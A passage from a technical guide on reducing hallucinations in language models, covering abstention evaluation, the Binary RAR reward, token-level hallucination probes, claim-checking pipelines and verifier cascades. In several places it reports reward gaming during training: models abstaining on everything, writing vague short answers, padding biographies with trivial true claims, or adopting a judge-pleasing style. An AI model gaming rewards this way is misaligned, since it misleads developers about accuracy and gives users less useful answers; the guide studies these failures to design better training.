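4. Record coverage and risk for every set, and also what the original model would have answered without any checking or abstention. For a claim checker, add the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the share of answers left empty.

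5. Fit any confidence probe on one set and test it on the others, and compare it with a simple classifier that sees only the text. If the classifier does as well, the probe adds nothing.

The original model's answers in the fourth step show whether the system declines the right questions. Suppose it answers 80% of the familiar questions with a risk of 8%, where the original model got 20% wrong. On a new subject, it answers 50% with a risk of 38%, where the original model got 40% wrong. The system declines more questions on the harder subject, but it picks them almost at random, so raising the threshold would mostly reduce the number of answers.

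Some of the later facts in the dated set may have been in the training data, so the questions also need to be run without search. A few right answers in that run don't prove a leak. GPT-OSS 120B's training data ended before any of the later Minecraft pages existed, but it still scored 19.8% on the questions about them, probably by guessing from the game's older rules.

Test questions should also be worded realistically. Each Minecraft question begins with a short story about what the player is doing, which tends to pull up familiar but unhelpful pages. When the researchers removed the stories, correct abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4% on average, so a test without them would have overstated how well the models abstain.

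About 200 answered questions per set are enough to measure a risk of 10% to within roughly four percentage points. A team that needs to show a risk below 1% would have to see no errors in about 300 answers. It should write down the acceptable risk and coverage for each set before seeing the results, because a good average can hide a set on which the system fails. It should also repeat the test whenever the model, index, prompt or kind of question users ask changes.

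## Combining claim checks with learned abstention

A developer can use both approaches in one system. They can use the verdicts from claim checking as a reward when training the model, as labels for a detector that needs little compute, or to decide whether the system should answer.

### Rewarding answers that no source contradicts

Most abstention training needs questions with known short answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compared the model's answers with web pages instead, so their method, Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), also works on long answers.

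1. The researchers collected factual requests from real chatbot conversations. They searched Google with an existing answer to each request, saved up to ten pages, and dropped requests with fewer than three.
2. During training, the model writes several answers to each request. A keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages for each answer.
3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer with the passages and looks for contradictions.
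4. The answer earns 1 if the larger model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

Skipping the split into claims made training two to four times as fast as using VeriScore for the reward.

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a right answer. In a GRPO group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the right answers and the abstentions all get an advantage of +1, and the wrong answers get −1. A model that refused everything would earn a perfect score. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model discourages this.

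In theory, that penalty preserves right answers. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, answers wrongly 72% of the time, and abstains 8% of the time. At β = 0.001, the probability of a wrong answer drops to practically zero, while right answers and abstentions keep their ratio, which gives 71% right answers and 29% abstentions. A real model can't reach this, because it often can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

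The penalty can also be too weak. In one test at β = 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and tripling β prevented this. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem, in which models avoid errors by including less information.

The table shows results for Qwen3 8B. PopQA and GPQA have short answers, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers Qwen3 8B's replies to a fixed competitor's.

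| Measure | Original | Graded VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Unsupported claims, WildHallucination | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Wrong answers, PopQA | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers, GPQA | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |

After training with Binary RAR, the model declined 55.2% of the PopQA questions. The share it answered correctly fell only from about 20% to 18%, so it avoided roughly 18 errors for each right answer it lost. When the researchers made it answer every question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so the training hadn't erased its factual knowledge. But when it could decline, 60% of its answers were still wrong. The researchers didn't compare it with a confidence threshold at the same answer rate, so a threshold might select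 questions to decline just as well.

The biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of supported claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). Training of this kind could therefore reduce the work of a later claim check and make it more effective. If a verifier with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate filtered both sets of biographies, about 34% of the remaining claims would be false for the original model and 11% for the trained one. The trained model's biographies would also need less than half as many verdicts. The verifier should be a different model from the one used in training, because the trained model may have learned to make errors that the training verifier misses.

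### Why the yes-or-no reward did better

A graded reward gives partial credit. If a biography of Edith Varrow has 19 true claims and one wrong year, it earns 0.95. Adding 20 trivial true claims raises the reward to 0.975 without fixing the year. Binary RAR gives 0 until the model corrects or removes the year.

Chen and colleagues saw this in the VeriScore-trained model, which added irrelevant facts and replaced details with vague statements. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, reports the same problem when the penalty is based on the share of false claims. It addresses this by giving low-value claims less weight.

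Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a cut-off of 0.5 still made the answers less helpful, so the yes-or-no format isn't the whole explanation. Having Qwen3-32B rate whole answers from 0 to 10 also made them less helpful, because the model being trained learned to write in a style that Qwen3-32B rated highly. The researchers conclude that the reward must be based on the whole answer and give no partial credit.

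The comparison may also favor Binary RAR. The researchers say they stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, but the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%. If they applied the rule less strictly to that model, some of the damage may come from training it for too long.

A graded reward produced more faithful answers and steadier training than a yes-or-no reward in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026). This may be because flawless answers can be too rare for a model to learn from a yes-or-no reward. If an answer has a 1% chance of being flawless, only 8% of groups of eight contain one, and the model learns nothing from the others. Binary RAR partly avoids this problem because it accepts claims that the pages don't mention. A team whose model almost never writes a flawless answer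 should probably start with a graded reward.

An independent test of Binary RAR is also worth waiting for. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) could not fully reproduce the results of any of five other methods for training models to be factual. When they applied all five to Llama 3.1 8B, they found almost no significant improvement over the model without this training. They used less training than the original studies, which may explain some of the failures.

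### A detector that works while the model writes

Claim checks can also produce labels for training a detector that doesn't need to search when it runs. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web to check the names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. It labelled each detail as supported, unsupported or lacking evidence, and the researchers counted details in the last two groups as invented.

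They then trained a probe on about 25,000 labelled answers. It estimates the chance that each token belongs to an invented detail. A name or date gets the highest score among its tokens, because often only one token is wrong, such as the last digits of a year. The probe adds almost no computation and can flag "1931" as soon as the model writes it. A stronger version also trains a small set of extra weights inside the model.

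The table shows detection rates for Llama 3.3 70B at a 10% false alarm rate.

| Text | Semantic entropy | Probe | Probe with extra weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| Trivia answers | 55% | 86% | 95% |

The trivia results are probably inflated, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right on all five tries or wrong on all five. The labels for long answers are also imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%, and in a test with planted errors, the labelling system caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

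Suppose Varrow's biography has 20 names and dates, one of them wrong. Even the stronger probe would flag about two true details on average and catch the wrong one 72% of the time, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. That is accurate enough to justify searching for a flagged detail, but not deleting it. The probe can also miss a false connection between real things, such as a claim that Varrow became a professor because of her catalogue.

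Probes trained on long answers worked nearly as well on trivia as those trained on trivia, but the reverse was not true. The probes also worked on text from other models, usually only slightly less well. A customer of a commercial provider could therefore run the provider's text through an open model and use that model's probe to check it.

Obeso and colleagues tested selective answering on SimpleQA. The system stopped writing and replied "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above 0.5. Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Per 100 questions, it made about 45 fewer errors and gave 12 fewer right answers. It avoided 3.9 errors for each right answer lost, compared with 2.6 for withholding answers at random. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of right answers too large for practical use.

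### Checking claims and then deciding whether to answer

The pipeline for scientific claims by Abdaljalil and colleagues checks claims before deciding whether to abstain. A language model splits a claim or question into two to four conditions and marks the critical ones. A small entailment model then compares each condition with every sentence in the evidence and records the strongest support and the strongest contradiction.

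A scientific claim fails if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, and passes only if the evidence supports all of them. Otherwise the label is "not enough information". The system also calculates a confidence score,

confidence = max |support − contradiction|

where the maximum is over the critical conditions. It abstains if the score is below a threshold.

This score can be high even when an important condition has no evidence. If the evidence strongly supports Varrow's birthplace but doesn't mention her professorship, the birthplace alone makes the system confident. The researchers mention using the lowest value instead of the highest, which would avoid this.

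They then removed parts of the pipeline to see which ones mattered. The table shows the risk at 80% coverage on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe.

| Version | GPT-5.2 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 65.6% | 66.3% |
| Without splitting | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Without abstention | 71.7% | 66.3% |

The researchers attribute the lower error more to abstention than to splitting or the choice of model. They suggest that the version without splitting looked safer because it abstained sooner. But the case against splitting is still fairly strong here, because that version was also more accurate when it answered everything, at 55% compared with 35% for GPT-5.2 and 37.5% for Mistral.

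The case for abstention is weaker, since removing it did not change Mistral's risk at this coverage. On PubMedQA, all six models in the main test also had a higher risk at 80% coverage than when they answered everything. For GPT-4o mini, the risk was 56% at 80% coverage and 51.5% at full coverage. The answers that the system withheld first were therefore right more often than the ones it kept.

Something probably went wrong in the test on the other dataset, SciFact, which seems to show a huge benefit from abstention. A version that had to give a definite verdict scored 0%, and one that ignored the evidence and always defaulted to "not enough information" scored 100%, so every test claim must have had that label. The order of steps in this pipeline is still sensible, but these results are poor evidence that it works.

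### Sending only doubtful answers to the checker

A cascade saves money by using a cheap confidence score first and checking only the doubtful answers. If the score costs *c* per answer, the system sends a share *u* of answers to a check that costs *C*, and the score picks out a share *h* of the wrong answers, then

- expected cost per answer = *c* + *uC*
- share of errors missed = 1 − *hd*

where *d* is the checker's detection rate.

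Suppose again that a model gets 40 of 100 short questions wrong and that the checker has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Checking an answer with Sol costs 0.4 cents. The cheap score comes from a probe that has a 10% false alarm rate and costs almost nothing to run. The table is based on the assumption that the probe's mistakes are independent of the checker's.

| Policy for 100 questions | Checking cost | Wrong answers shown | Right answers withheld |
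|---|---|---|---|
| Check every answer | $0.40 | 8 | 3 |
| Cascade, probe finds 86% of errors | $0.16 | 12.5 | 0.3 |
| Cascade, probe finds 60% of errors | $0.12 | 20.8 | 0.3 |
| Check a random 40% | $0.16 | 27.2 | 1.2 |
| Withhold everything the 86% probe flags | $0 | 5.6 | 6 |

The better cascade reduces checking by 60% compared with checking every answer, but it shows 4.5 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Withholding the doubtful answers requires no checking and shows the fewest wrong answers. Checking them instead lets through 5.7 right answers, but also 6.9 wrong ones. So the check is most useful if it can correct a wrong answer instead of only deleting it.

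A cascade also never checks the errors that the model makes with full confidence, such as popular misconceptions. A developer should check a random sample of the confident answers to estimate how many errors get through.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested a cascade of two verifiers on 495 human-labelled claims. Jev, a cheap model that returns only a verdict and a probability, judged each claim first. The cascade then sent about 30% of the claims to GPT-6 Astra.

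| Verifier | Cost per 1,000 claims | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | $0.05 | 73.3% | 23.2% |
| Astra alone | $8.93 | 73.8% | 14.1% |
| Cascade | $2.92 | 74.1% | 19.2% |

The three had about equal balanced accuracy, but the cascade passed about a third more unsupported claims than Astra. Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random gave about the same balanced accuracy, so the savings came from using Astra less often, not from choosing the right claims to send. Choosing well could have helped, because Jev alone was right on 41 claims and Astra alone on 34. But Jev's confidence only moderately predicted which of its verdicts were wrong.

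The quality of the confidence score matters in other tasks too. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), cascades for grading students' work cut costs by 49% to 81%. Quality fell by a statistically significant amount only with the Gemini models, where the small model's confidence predicted its errors poorly. Estimates of savings also have to include the cost of the confidence score. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) found that counting only the call that produced the final answer overstated a cascade's savings by 32%.

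### How to choose

These five steps narrow the choice:

1. **Answer length.** If most answers contain one fact, withholding whole answers is reasonable. If they contain many, the system should remove or correct single claims.
2. **Sources.** Claim checking needs a reliable source that covers most of the claims. Without one, the choice is between abstention training and a confidence threshold.
3. **Cost of an error.** Checking a short answer pays for itself if *qdE* > *C* + (1 − *q*)*aL*. Here *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *E* the cost of an error, *a* the false alarm rate and *L* the cost of withholding a right answer. With the rates above and *L* at ten cents, an error must cost more than 2 cents if 40% of answers are wrong, but more than 56 cents if only 2% are.
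4. **Volume.** Training makes more sense for a service with millions of answers.
5. **Expected shift.** If the facts or the model will change often, the developer should rely on parts that are easy to update, such as a source or a threshold.

The table applies these steps to three invented services.

| | Medical answers | Short facts | Reports with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 claims | 1 claim | 60 claims, 40 references |
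| Sources | Guidelines, drug reference | Web search | Cited papers, publication indexes |
| Cost of an error | Very high | A few cents | High |
| Volume | 10,000 a month | 100,000 a day | 200 a month |
| Likely shift | Revised guidelines | News | New papers |
| Main method | Check every claim | Threshold, then search | Check every reference and claim |

The medical service shouldn't use a cascade. Checking every claim with Sol costs about $550 a month. If the stronger probe chose which claims to check, the cost would fall to about $120, but the share of false claims caught would fall from 80% to 58%. If one answer in 100 contains a dangerous error, about 22 more of these errors would reach patients each month, and the service would save about $19 per additional error.

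Checking everything isn't enough either, because verifiers still do poorly on medical claims. The service should take doses only from an approved drug reference, withhold the whole recommendation if the dose fails the check, and have a pharmacist review the flags. Abstention training can help with questions that lack necessary details, such as the patient's age. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* reports that teaching a model to refuse unanswerable questions is straightforward and doesn't harm its other abilities. The Minecraft results are a reason to test whether the model also starts refusing answerable questions.

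The short-fact assistant answers 2.5 million questions in 25 days, which is enough to justify the cost of training. A good starting point is to train the model for accuracy and use a probe to find doubtful answers. The system can then search when an answer is doubtful and abstain only if the search fails. Questions about recent events should go straight to search, and premise checks should run only on questions that a probe flags.

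If the assistant uses a commercial model without access to its internal state, the developer needs a confidence score that doesn't rely on that access. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) cites earlier work in which token probability worked better than agreement between repeated answers on short questions answered from memory. Zhang and colleagues found that agreement worked better with models that reason before answering, so the developer should test both scores on the model the assistant uses.

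The report writer produces too little text to justify abstention training. Checking a report's claims costs about 17 cents, so at 200 reports a month the training would take about 25 years to pay for itself. The system should look up every reference in a publication index and compare each claim with the passage it cites. If two of a report's 40 references are faulty, a checker as good as CiteAudit's own system would catch both about 90% of the time and wrongly flag about two genuine ones, and an editor can easily review four flags. If the writer is an open model, a probe could also pause it at a doubtful reference, before it bases the next paragraph on a paper that may not exist.

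If volume grows enough to justify training the report writer, the reward should cover how the writer uses sources as well as what it writes. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support agent whose reward combined the precision and coverage of its claims. In early runs, the agent almost stopped consulting its knowledge base. A small bonus for retrieving the relevant sections, scaled by the precision of the answer, increased retrieval and slightly reduced hallucinations. Doubling the bonus raised the hallucination rate to 30.7%, so the developers kept the smaller bonus.
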